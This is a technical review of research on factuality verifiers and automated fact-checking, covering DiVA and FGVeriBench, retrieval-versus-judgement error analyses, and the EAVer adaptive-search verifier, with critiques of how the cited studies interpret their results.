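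$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;m-(f(x,y^+,t^+)-f(x,y^-,t^-))\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ is the more factual answer and $y^-$ is the less factual one. The compressed search records for the two answers are $t^+$ and $t^-$, and $f$ is the score. The margin $m$ is 0.1, so the loss is zero when the more factual answer scores at least 0.1 higher than the other.

For example, one question asks for the famous bridge in the home city of an opera's composer. The composer is Vivaldi and the city is Venice. DiVA scored "Ponte di Rialto" 0.4448, "Venice" 0.3479 and "Ponte Vecchio", a bridge in Florence, 0.2119. If the first two answers were a training pair, their scores would differ by 0.0969 and the loss would be 0.0031. The Rialto answer scored 0.2329 higher than the Ponte Vecchio one, so that pair would have no loss. If those two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.3329.

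Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so the classifier can't lower this loss by relying on a cue that depends only on the question, such as an obscure topic. It can still lower the loss by relying on cues in the wording of the answers or in the search records.

The loss also leaves the scores without a fixed meaning. The correct bridge scored only 0.44, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject it.

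Huang and colleagues made the pairs from questions in the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They generated several answers to each question and had an advanced language model grade every answer against a reference. They then drew pairs of a better and a worse answer at random, had the model confirm which answer was better, and ran the search for each answer.

### FGVeriBench

The benchmark, FGVeriBench, has 1,679 questions from six datasets. Three datasets contain general questions and three contain multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. Each question has three answers, ranked from most to least factual. For the Citibank question, the order is James Madison, James Monroe, Barack Obama.

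Huang and colleagues collected answers from a range of language models, had a proprietary model grade them as correct, intermediate or incorrect, and randomly drew one answer of each grade. A language model and three graduate students then checked the ranking. If at least two students rejected it, Huang and colleagues dropped the question. The students agreed with one another only 64.8% of the time, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that fine-grained annotation is difficult. The students were checking a ranking that a model had proposed, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

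The intermediate answers probably cause much of the difficulty, because their rank depends on more than truth. Alice Delamar's father was American, and one model's response to a question about his nationality was that it had no information on her. That refusal ranks above the false answer "French". In the Vivaldi example, "Venice" isn't a bridge, but it ranks above the wrong bridge.

The benchmark uses two measures, Precision@1 and Kendall's tau. Precision@1 is the share of questions on which the most factual answer gets the highest score. Kendall's tau compares the whole order. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A verifier that ranks Monroe first, Madison second and Obama third gets no credit for Precision@1, but its tau is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. Random scoring gives an average Precision@1 of 33% and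 an average tau of 0.

Refusals are an easy cue for a classifier without evidence. If the middle answer were always a refusal, a classifier that put refusals in the middle and ordered the other two at random would get a Precision@1 of 50% without using any factual knowledge. Its average tau would still be 0, so tau is the safer measure here.

### What search added

These are the results with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the datasets of each type.

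| Verifier | General: Precision@1 | General: tau | Multi-hop: Precision@1 | Multi-hop: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no search | 72.2% | 0.60 | 62.5% | 0.43 |
| DiVA | 88.4% | 0.86 | 79.9% | 0.75 |
| DiVA without compression | 82.9% | 0.79 | 67.8% | 0.58 |
| Generative verifier, no search | 71.0% | 0.61 | 56.4% | 0.38 |
| Generative verifier with search | 79.9% | 0.74 | 65.7% | 0.54 |
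| Generative scorer (1 to 10) with search | 79.9% | 0.74 | 71.6% | 0.55 |

DiVA is far more accurate than the classifier without search. Assuming no ties, the tau values imply that the share of answer pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 20% to 7% on general questions and from 28% to 13% on multi-hop ones. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Precision@1 rose from 68.8% to 87.7% on general questions and from 59.7% to 83.6% on multi-hop ones. The gain also extended beyond the training datasets. With Qwen2.5-7B, DiVA scored higher on TriviaQA and PopQA, which supplied no training questions, than on Natural Questions.

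However, DiVA's scorer receives written reasoning as well as evidence, from an agent that has seen the competing answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Two other results isolate it better. Adding search to the generative verifier, which could already reason and compare the answers, raised its Precision@1 by about nine points on both types of question. And when Huang and colleagues changed only where DiVA could search, its average tau was 0.74 with Wikipedia alone, 0.79 with the web alone and 0.80 with both. So the facts found by search do make a difference, and Qwen2.5-7B must have lacked some of them.

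DiVA was also more accurate on questions where GPT-4 judged the search results relevant to more of the candidate answers. This is weaker evidence, because relevant results are easier to find for well-known subjects, which models also learn more about in training.

DiVA's lead over the generative verifiers with search is harder to interpret because its scorer was trained on pairs made in much the same way as the benchmark, while the generative verifiers had no such training.

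Compressing the search record adds no new evidence, but it surprisingly raised the scorer's Precision@1 on multi-hop questions from 67.8% to 79.9%. This accounts for about 12 of the 17 points that separate DiVA from the classifier without search. With Qwen3-4B, compression contributed only about 5 of 24 points, so its share of the gain depends on the model.

One possible reason is that the full record was too long for the scorer. The scorer's training settings limit its input to 1,024 tokens, and several rounds of search can easily produce more text than that. If the limit cut off part of the full record, compression would have restored some of the missing facts. The other possible reason is that the compressed record gives the scorer the agent's conclusion, which is easier to use than facts.

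### The evidence that classifiers without search use cues

Huang and colleagues present DiVA as a remedy for classifiers that are "often dependent on spurious statistical cues" because they lack external knowledge. They cite *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as an example of such a classifier, but the detector in that work is GPT-4 with a prompt, not a classifier. It splits a response into factual statements and labels each one true, false or unknown. Its labels matched human labels 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the subject.

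Li, Chen and colleagues did train one model that outputs a score, a reward model that learned from pairs of a hallucinated response and GPT-4's correction of it. They used it to fine-tune two other language models but did not test what its scores depended on. The fine-tuned models' responses became more concise, which could mean that the reward model favoured short text, or that the corrected versions were shorter because GPT-4 had cut the errors.

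The citation may be a mistake. DiVA's bibliography includes another 2024 work whose first author is named Li, and that work, HHEM-2.1-Open, is a classifier.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates models that score long responses, makes a similar claim about classifiers. Most classifiers got about 70% of the mathematical reasoning pairs right, while the best generative model got 90%. The paper's explanation is that classifiers don't write out their reasoning and so "can only rely on statistical features", which it says limits them to about 70%. The paper doesn't test which features they use. Its results also contradict the limit, since a classifier with only 3 billion parameters scored 78.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1.

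DiVA's experiments don't test for cues either. In one experiment, larger versions of the classifier without search do better than smaller ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier relying "solely on internal knowledge", which grows with size. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that such classifiers often depend on cues. A classifier may well use both, but no experiment in the paper measures how much it relies on each. The limitations section doesn't mention cues.

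The accuracy scores can't fill this gap. The classifier without search scored 62.5% on multi-hop questions. If it picks at random among the three answers whenever it doesn't know the fact, it must know about 44% of the facts to reach that score. If it can always recognize the middle answer from its wording and only has to guess between the other two, it needs to know only 25%. Adding search could raise either kind of classifier to 79.9%.

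The gain therefore shows that the classifier lacked knowledge. It doesn't show whether the classifier relied on spurious cues without search, or whether DiVA's scorer still does when the search finds nothing helpful. Search results can also add cues, such as labels that rate how trustworthy a source is. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tests this by swapping the labels.

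### Does the agent hand its verdict to the scorer?

The compression step's prompt requires the model to end with a "Final Verdict" of correct, incorrect or intermediate, the same categories that the proprietary model used to build FGVeriBench. A scorer that received this line could do well by turning each verdict into a number.

Huang and colleagues probably removed the verdict line, because they describe the compressed record as containing only facts and reasoning, and their published examples have no such line. But the record can still reveal the verdict. One question asks for the Roman god of the underworld, and one of the answers is "Hades", who is Greek. In the compressed record for that answer, the reasoning includes the phrase "incorrect for the specific query", and even the list of useful facts includes a statement that Hades isn't the correct name in a strictly Roman context, so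 a scorer could rank the answer low without comparing anything.

The effect of model size is consistent with this. When Huang and colleagues varied the size of the scorer and kept the 7-billion-parameter agent, DiVA's results stayed roughly the same. Smaller agents failed to search effectively and gave the scorer no valid information. Most of the difficult work evidently happens before the scorer reads anything. A small scorer could easily read off a conclusion, but it could just as easily check whether a name in the answer matches one in a short list of facts.

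The Vivaldi example also provides some evidence that the scorer does more than repeat a verdict. The compressed records for all three answers contain nearly the same facts and no verdict on whether the answer is right, but the scorer still put the answers in the right order. The record for the correct answer may have helped, because it gives the bridge's Italian name exactly as the answer does.

DiVA also beats the generative verifier that uses the same model and search by 14 points on multi-hop questions. The scorer may not be the reason, because the generative verifier ranks all three answers at once, while DiVA's compression step considers them one at a time, which may be more accurate. The paper lacks a baseline that ranks the answers by the compression step's verdict line alone. If that baseline got close to 79.9%, the scorer would contribute little beyond breaking ties.

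If the classifier only passes on the agent's verdict, DiVA could still be useful, because the final score depends on the facts when the agent reasons correctly from the evidence. But the score would also reflect the agent's mistakes, and the experiment would be a poor test of whether a classifier can learn to judge evidence itself.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest question to test is whether the classifier without search uses spurious cues. One test is to run a word-based claim-only baseline on FGVeriBench-style answers and see how far above 33% it scores. Another is to match the answers in style, so that "James Madison" is compared with "Barack Obama" and never with a refusal or a full sentence. If the classifier is much less accurate on the matched answers, it probably relied on style in the original ones. Running DiVA on the same answers would show whether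 search makes the scorer less sensitive to style.

Such a test could follow the design used in *Long-form RewardBench*. Huang, He and colleagues made two copies of long responses, inserting false facts into one and similar true facts at the same places in the other. The two copies had the same length and almost the same wording. A classifier did better when the errors were near the end of the response, although position doesn't affect whether a statement is false.

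Swapping the search records between answers would test whether DiVA's scorer uses the evidence. In the underworld example, the scorer would see the correct answer, "Dis Pater", with the record for "Hades", and "Hades" with the record for "Dis Pater". Both records come from the same search and identify the same Roman god, so the scorer should mostly rank the answers in the same order if it compares them with the facts, and reverse the order if it follows the agent's conclusions.

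Editing the facts should have the opposite effect. If the tester changes every record in the Vivaldi example to name the Ponte Vecchio as Venice's most famous bridge, a scorer that uses the evidence should now rank that answer first, while one that relies on memory or wording would still rank the Rialto first.

The answer has to stay fixed in these tests. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) points out that a standard swap, by contrast, may replace the claim along with the evidence.

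Such tests are practical, and *SURE-RAG* (2026) reports one that changed the evidence given to a trained verifier while keeping the question and answer fixed. The verifier gave the answer a lower probability of being supported in every case where partial, insufficient or irrelevant text replaced the full evidence, and in 97% of cases where the new text refuted the answer. On average, the probability fell by 0.42 for partial evidence and by between 0.74 and 0.80 for the other three types of replacement.

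A verifier can still pass a swap test without checking what the new text says about the claim, since it might lower its score just because the text looks off topic. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) paired the same claims with sufficient and insufficient evidence and found that success depended heavily on training. A classifier passed 81% of the swaps when its insufficient training examples were random, irrelevant texts, but only 54% when they were near misses from a search engine. According to the paper, these tests don't prove that a classifier uses evidence cleanly. For DiVA, editing one fact inside a relevant record would be more informative than substituting an unrelated record.

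Scoring the records without the answers would show how much the agent's records reveal about which answer is correct. Hansen and colleagues ran a similar test with search snippets, and their BERT model scored higher without the claim. In DiVA, each answer has its own compressed record, so the scorer could still rank three records with the answers removed. The tester would also need to replace the answer's name in the record with a placeholder so that the scorer couldn't recover the answer. If Precision@1 stayed near 88% on general questions, it would mean that the records already contain the verdict.

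*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a way to measure this more precisely. It was designed to test whether an explanation helps one model predict another model's output $\hat y$. An explanation $e$ "leaks" if the predictor can recover the output from the explanation alone, in which case $k=1$, and otherwise $k=0$. Within each group, the measure is the accuracy with the input $x$ and the explanation, minus the accuracy with the input alone:

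$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Bigr).$$

Each indicator is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, $n_k$ is the size of the group, and the score is the average of $\mathrm{LAS}_0$ and $\mathrm{LAS}_1$. For DiVA, the input would be the question, the answer and the retrieved facts, and the explanation would be the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning raised accuracy by 30 points where it leaked the label and by 1 point where it didn't, the scorer would mostly be relying on the agent's stated conclusions. Some leakage in DiVA would be unsurprising, since human explanations leaked the label about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

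The most demanding test would make the reasoning and the facts disagree. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) does this for question answering, using HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two of the datasets in FGVeriBench. It replaces the correct answer throughout the evidence with a false one of the same type, then pairs the evidence with reasoning written for the other version. Asking for the answer in a separate call, instead of letting the model continue from the old reasoning, made two of the models follow the evidence 45 to 62 percentage points more often, and a third, Qwen3-14B, 25 to 54 points more often.

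DiVA's scorer also works in a separate step, which may help. But unlike those models, it was trained on records in which the reasoning and the facts usually agreed, so its training didn't teach it which to follow when they conflict.

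## Whether the search or the judgement causes the remaining errors

A verifier that searches can still be wrong because its search missed the evidence or because it misused the evidence it found. More searching can help only with the first problem. Accuracy alone doesn't show which problem caused an error, and two studies that tried to separate them seem to disagree. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) attributes most errors to retrieval. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) found that when evidence was easy to find, most errors came after the search had succeeded. Much of the disagreement comes from how hard each study made it to find the evidence.

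### Gold evidence against retrieved evidence

Usmanova and colleagues tested nine models on four datasets. AVeriTeC contains real political and social media claims taken from fact-checking websites, and its gold evidence is questions and answers written by annotators. ClimateCheck contains informal social media claims about the climate, which the models must check against 394,269 scientific abstracts. SciFact contains biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with sentences from Wikipedia.

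Some of the models were classifiers trained on claims alone, such as Longformer, a pretrained language model for long texts. The team also ran Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with and without one-shot retrieval. The last two models, SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, are fact-checking systems that took the top two places in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC. The table shows accuracy, and the last column shows how many points Llama 70B gained when gold evidence replaced retrieved evidence.

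| Dataset | Longformer, claim only | Llama 70B, claim only | Llama 70B, with search | SANCTUARY, with search | Gain from gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 57.5% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 70.9% | 14 |
| SciFact | 46.1% | 47.0% | 47.3% | 70.2% | 18 |
| ClimateCheck | 61.8% | 53.9% | 34.5% | 37.0% | 15 |
| ClimateFEVER | 44.1% | 24.0% | 44.2% | 44.6% | 22 |

Llama 8B gained 14 to 20 points when given gold evidence. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, and retrieval did perform poorly. On ClimateCheck, a simple word-matching search returned only 8% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results, and SANCTUARY's search returned 12%.

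### When retrieved evidence makes a verifier worse

On ClimateCheck, every system that had retrieved evidence did worse than Longformer and even a simple word-based classifier, which scored 60.2%. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU scored 37.0% and 39.7%, not far above the 34.9% for random guessing.

Bad evidence explains some of the remaining errors. People on social media write about the climate in words that scientists don't use, so a search that matches words often finds the wrong papers. For a post like "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis", one search returned an unrelated abstract about sea-surface temperature, and the model answered "not enough information". That answer was reasonable given the abstract, but the gold label was "supports".

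Cues in the claims explain another part. The word-based classifier has no pretraining, so any gain over chance must come from patterns in its training claims. Its macro F1 was 27 points above random guessing on ClimateCheck, compared with 7 to 15 points on the other datasets. Some of these patterns may be stylistic and others topical. People repeat the same climate claims in different words, so a classifier that has seen several false posts about one topic can guess that the next one is false too. Training on ClimateCheck also gave the classifier an advantage over Llama, which had no such training.

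The size of the gap is uncertain because the published ClimateCheck scores are inconsistent. SANCTUARY's macro F1 is 0.31 in the main results, but its scores for the three labels average 0.51. Llama 70B with evidence has a similar mismatch, 0.32 against 0.50. If the higher figures are right, the claim-only classifiers still score higher, at about 0.62, but evidence raised Llama 70B's score from 0.45 to 0.50. The accuracies may also come from different test sets. Llama's claim-only accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 605, and its accuracies with evidence match whole numbers out of 142.

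### One judge with four kinds of evidence

In a smaller experiment, Usmanova and colleagues avoided the problem of different test sets by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims each time and changing only the evidence.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One-shot retrieval | 38.1% | 60.0% |
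| Iterative search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The iterative search followed a method that Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) introduced in *FIRE*. At each step, the model either gives a verdict or asks for another search. In this version, Opus started with a few passages and could request one more round with eight passages. It requested it for 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the ClimateCheck claims.

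On AVeriTeC, iterative search raised the number of correct verdicts from 24 to 30. On ClimateCheck the number fell from 33 to 31, a difference too small to mean much. Opus often stopped searching too early. It settled 47 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims without a second round, and at least 17 of those 47 verdicts were wrong, because it got 33 wrong overall and only 16 claims had a second round. A second round might not have corrected them, since it searched the same documents.

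Opus got 51 AVeriTeC claims right with no evidence, but only 24 with one-shot retrieval. With gold evidence it got 55. The instructions are a likely reason for the drop with retrieval. The prompts that Usmanova and colleagues published for Llama define "not enough information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide. If Opus had similar instructions, it may have correctly answered "not enough information" based on the retrieved passages and been marked wrong because the gold label was "refuted". A breakdown of its errors by verdict would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

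The 81% also doesn't show that Opus could check a new claim without evidence. AVeriTeC dates from 2023 and draws on published fact-checks, so Opus may have been trained on text about many of these claims. The score with gold evidence may be too high as well, because an annotator's answer can contain the fact-checker's conclusion.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues recorded which passages each search found, which ones reached the judge and what the judge did with them. They used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a later set written to be difficult for fact-checking systems) and 100 from AVeriTeC. Qwen 3.5, a language model with 9 billion parameters, directed the searches and judged the claims. The judge could read at most eight passages per claim.

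The study compared methods that search by shared words, by similarity of meaning, by both, or using a graph of people, places and other entities. It also compared four search controllers, which decide what to search for and when to stop. The simplest searches once. The "gate" checks after each search whether a fact is missing and, if so, searches for it. The "ledger" writes up to three questions in advance, searches for each and follows up on any that remain unanswered.

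The dependency controller handles claims where one search depends on the result of another. To check "The founder of Acme was born in France", it would find who founded Acme, then the town where that person was born, then the country that town is in. A tool agent could choose when to search, read or reorder passages.

For the main test, Pavlíček and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find. The FEVER claims shared a store of 46 passages and the FEVER 2.0 claims shared one of 52, all taken from the gold evidence. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of annotators' questions and answers. One search that matched on both shared words and meaning returned all the gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

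More searching could therefore add almost nothing, and no controller beat a single search. The dependency controller lost 14 to 23 points, partly because the model often failed to produce its plans and intermediate answers in the required format.

The system with a single search still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. In 56 of those cases, the judge had complete gold evidence. The most common error, made 34 times, was to return "not enough information" for a claim labelled supported or refuted. The judge had complete evidence in 33 of those 34 cases.

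### Fifteen abstentions and eighteen overturned verdicts

The judge's own verdict was "not enough information" in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, automatic rules overturned a different verdict from the judge.

One of the 18 is the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, and marked the passage as refuting it, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field.

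A rule then replaced the verdict with "not enough information" because the judge had not marked any passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of at least 0.6. The final answer was wrong, even though the search had succeeded and the reasoning was right.

The table shows what the rules overturned in the 18 cases, and how often the judge's verdict had been correct.

| Reason for overturning the verdict | Cases | Judge was correct |
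|---|---|---|
| The verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| The judge marked no passage as clearly on the side of the verdict | 3 | 3 |
| The claim seemed to report what somebody said, and a review rejected the verdict | 8 | 7 |
| The judge reported conflicting evidence without clear passages on both sides | 2 | 0 |

So the rules changed ten correct verdicts to wrong ones. In the other eight cases, the judge had already given the wrong label, so switching off the rules would only have replaced one wrong answer with another.

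A better rule could have corrected some of those eight. In all five cases where the verdict contradicted the reasoning, the judge's marks on the passages pointed to the correct label. Two of the five claims contain a negation, as the Labor Day claim does, but the judge's errors on them were the opposite of those caused by the FEVER cue, where "did not" pushed classifiers toward "refuted".

The most harmful rule was the review of reported statements, which was triggered by words such as "said" and "declared". A second call to the model then checked whether the passages established who had said what, and when. The word "declared" triggered a review of the claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" as of March 11, 2020. The review rejected a correct refutation that relied on a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date. The rule also reviewed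 "35% of revenue goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb.

Across all 293 claims, the rules made ten correct verdicts wrong and five wrong verdicts correct. Most of the loss was on AVeriTeC, where accuracy fell from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% that always answering "refuted" would achieve. A developer who looked only at the final accuracy would probably blame the judge for being too cautious.

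The judge's own 15 abstentions often came from a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated source, but the judge required evidence about the event itself. In another, it didn't divide two numbers to check a percentage. Some of the abstentions seem defensible. For example, the judge didn't treat evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film as proof that it isn't a horror film, since a film can be both.

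Claude proposed these explanations after reading the cases, and nobody validated them independently. The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies, so it doesn't depend on the explanations.

### The same claims with full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then repeated the test with much larger collections, using 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims and 55 million passages from archived web pages for AVeriTeC. The table gives accuracy with the small stores and the full collections. Every method except the tool agent uses the search that matches both words and meaning.

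| Method | FEVER, small | FEVER, full | FEVER 2.0, small | FEVER 2.0, full | AVeriTeC, small | AVeriTeC, full | Model calls per claim, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0% | 62.0% | 74.2% | 57.0% | 65.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 55.9% | 65.0% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 81.0% | 63.0% | 69.9% | 57.0% | 64.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 51.6% | 65.0% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

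Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and no form of adaptive search recovered the loss. Differences of a few points between methods mean little here, because the single search's accuracy changed by 2 to 5 points when the team ran it again on the full collections. Nearly all the requests to the judge were identical, and the settings should have removed randomness. In a later run that kept one copy of the model loaded throughout, the gate was 1 to 4 points more accurate than a single search.

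The tool agent searched harder when evidence was harder to find, but it passed complete gold evidence to the judge less often than the single search did. On FEVER, the agent found complete evidence for 48 of 66 claims but passed it on for only 43, while the single search passed it on for 54.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested the agent on 714 new FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims. It scored 1.5 points below the single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points below to 2.1 above, so a large benefit on such claims is unlikely. They did not run a larger test on AVeriTeC, where the agent's 6-point lead has an interval from −3 to +15, so a useful gain is still possible there.

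These results don't contradict DiVA's large improvement, because Huang and colleagues compared agentic search with no search, not with a single search. FEVER is also poorly suited to showing the benefits of repeated searching, because 87% of its claims have evidence consisting of one sentence (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*).

### What the judge did with more text

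Missing evidence explains little of the lost accuracy on the Wikipedia claims. With the full collection, the judge received complete evidence for 109 of the 128 supported and refuted claims, down from 127, but the system got 101 of those claims right both times.

The judge may have found other passages that settled the claims, already known the facts, or relied on the claims' wording. Relying on wording is plausible on FEVER because RoBERTa could correctly classify 79% of the dataset's supported and refuted claims without evidence. Running Qwen on the claims alone would show how much of its accuracy depends on evidence, but the study has no such baseline.

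Nearly all of the loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of them right with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. For 39 of these claims, the small store contained nothing about the subject, so the judge only had to recognise that the passages were off topic. With the small stores, it made one mistake on those 39 claims and 15 on the other 26, where the store contained sentences about a related claim.

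The full Wikipedia has pages about all of these subjects, and the judge usually gave a firm verdict after reading them. The judge seems much better at recognizing irrelevant text than relevant but incomplete text. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether some of the firm verdicts were justified, so the annotators may have missed evidence in a few cases.

Older classifiers had a similar weakness. Atanasova and colleagues removed words or sentences from gold evidence and asked people whether the remaining text was still sufficient. BERT and two similar models detected only 21% of the cases where a missing adverb or similar modifier made the evidence insufficient, and 63% of those where a missing date did. Training on evidence with parts removed improved their F1 on this task by up to 17.8 points.

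### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A simple model helps to reconcile the results. Suppose a search finds the necessary evidence for a fraction $q$ of claims. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy with that evidence and $b$ its accuracy with whatever a failed search returns. If the search fails equally often on easy and difficult claims, accuracy is

$$qa+(1-q)b,$$

and replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raises it by

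$$(1-q)(a-b).$$

In the small stores, $q$ was about 0.99, so gold evidence could hardly have helped, and almost every remaining error had to come after the search. The finding that 33 of 34 mistaken abstentions had complete evidence is therefore weak evidence of how often searches fail in practice. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests, $q$ was low, so gold evidence could help a lot.

But a large gain from gold evidence can also reflect the judge's errors, because the gain depends on $b$, and a judge that handles useless evidence badly has a low $b$. On the 63 AVeriTeC claims, gold evidence raised Opus's accuracy by 49 points over one-shot retrieval. If Opus had ignored the retrieved passages and kept its claim-only verdicts, it would have gained 43 of those 49 points without any improvement in the search.

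That wouldn't be a good general policy, because those verdicts rest on memory and possibly on cues. But it does show that Usmanova and colleagues are wrong to attribute the whole gap to retrieval.

Pavlíček and colleagues' own results are closer to the other study's conclusion when the evidence is hard to find. This table shows the number of errors the single search made on claims with gold evidence across all three datasets.

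| What happened to the gold evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

In the full collections, 68 of the 90 errors followed a gap in the evidence, but many of these gaps may not have caused the error. All 37 claims in the first row are from AVeriTeC, where the test was whether the collection contained every web page that the annotators cited. Accuracy was 38% on claims with a cited page missing and 33% on claims with every page present, so having all the pages in the collection didn't help by itself. The search found every cited page and passed them all to the judge for only six claims.

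Some errors come from flawed datasets or debatable claims rather than from the search or the judgement. Xie and colleagues examined 135 mistakes by FIRE and attributed 44 to the datasets, which contained wrong labels and "claims" that were only a name. They attributed another 50 to missing or wrong knowledge, 26 to faulty or overly strict reasoning, and 15 to debatable opinions. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors, and both models considered 38% of them debatable or due to a wrong label. Usmanova and colleagues suggest treating differences of less than about 5 points as noise.

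### How far the results extend to stronger models

The best-supported finding is that judges misuse evidence they have. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same passages for the same 293 claims. For the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, each model wrongly answered "not enough information" between 17 and 82 times. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model made this error least often, while the 122-billion-parameter one made it 28 times. Eight of the ten models also made the Labor Day mistake, in which the verdict contradicts the judge's own marks on the passages.

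The team didn't check whether those passages contained complete evidence, so the models may have been right to abstain in some cases.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on statements taken from scientific papers. The models had to decide whether the paper supported each statement, and the correct answer was always yes. The researchers inspected 30 errors from each model. In 83 of these 150 errors, the model had the right passage but rejected the statement because the passage lacked a small detail, such as an exact count. In 54, the search had missed the passage, and the other 13 were unreadable outputs. Excessive strictness is therefore not limited to one small Qwen model, although none of these five was a top model either.

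A judge can also err in the opposite direction. In Bakke and Heggelund's experiments on AVeriTeC, Llama 3.1 8B answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of claims from memory, but the full system with search did so for only 2.4%. Whether a verifier abstains too often depends on the model, the prompt and the rest of the system, so a bias found in one system may not appear in another.

The failure of adaptive search may not extend to stronger models. Pavlíček and colleagues tested every controller with the same 9-billion-parameter model, which sometimes repeated actions, dropped evidence it had found and produced invalid plans, and a better model could avoid many of these mistakes. Opus 4.8 is a much stronger judge, but Usmanova and colleagues allowed it only one extra round of search, on 118 claims in total, so their test is weak evidence of what a capable agent could do with a good search engine.

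The benefit of search will also depend on whether the model lacks the facts. When Xie and colleagues let GPT-4o search, its F1 on false claims rose from 0.57 to 0.68 on one dataset but fell by 0.02 to 0.03 on two others, which they think consist mostly of common knowledge. In a separate test with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, requiring at least one search per claim nearly doubled the search cost without improving the results.

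Many benchmarks also give a capable agent little chance to show its abilities. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed 24,100 reasoning traces on nine datasets and found that most claims required only direct evidence extraction, while few required combining several sentences or reasoning about numbers. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the traces, and another model might have approached the claims differently. A fairer test of adaptive search would use claims that are too recent for the model to have memorized and that require several linked facts, and would record whether those facts reached the judge. All the controllers above also relied on prompts to decide when to search, and a model trained to make that decision might do better.

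## EAVer: a verifier trained to decide when to search

*EAVer*, released in September 2026, trains a small language model to decide when to search instead of relying on a prompt. The model checks long answers, which can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't very useful.

Most earlier systems are fixed pipelines that split an answer into short claims, then search for evidence on each one and judge it separately. FActScore reports the share of claims that a reliable source supports. SAFE runs up to five Google searches per claim, basing each query on the results so far. VeriScore first drops statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions. A later system, VeriFastScore, searches sentence by sentence and uses one fine-tuned model to extract and judge the claims together.

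Checking each claim separately wastes searches. If an answer mentions Einstein's birthplace, nationality and Nobel Prize, SAFE can run 15 searches, many of which will return the same pages. In EAVer's tests, SAFE averaged 107 searches per answer.

### Grouping claims and limiting searches

EAVer first lists the claims in an answer and gives each one a topic, such as "einstein", and a confidence level of high, medium or low. It then judges the claims one topic at a time. If its confidence is high for every claim on a topic, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it first searches and writes a one-sentence summary of the evidence. The summary stays in the model's context, so the model can also use it for later claims.

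On FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels, EAVer averaged 4.1 searches per answer. The average rose to 5.7 without the summaries, 6.4 without grouping and 7.7 without the confidence rule. Despite the extra searches, macro-F1 fell by about two points in each case.

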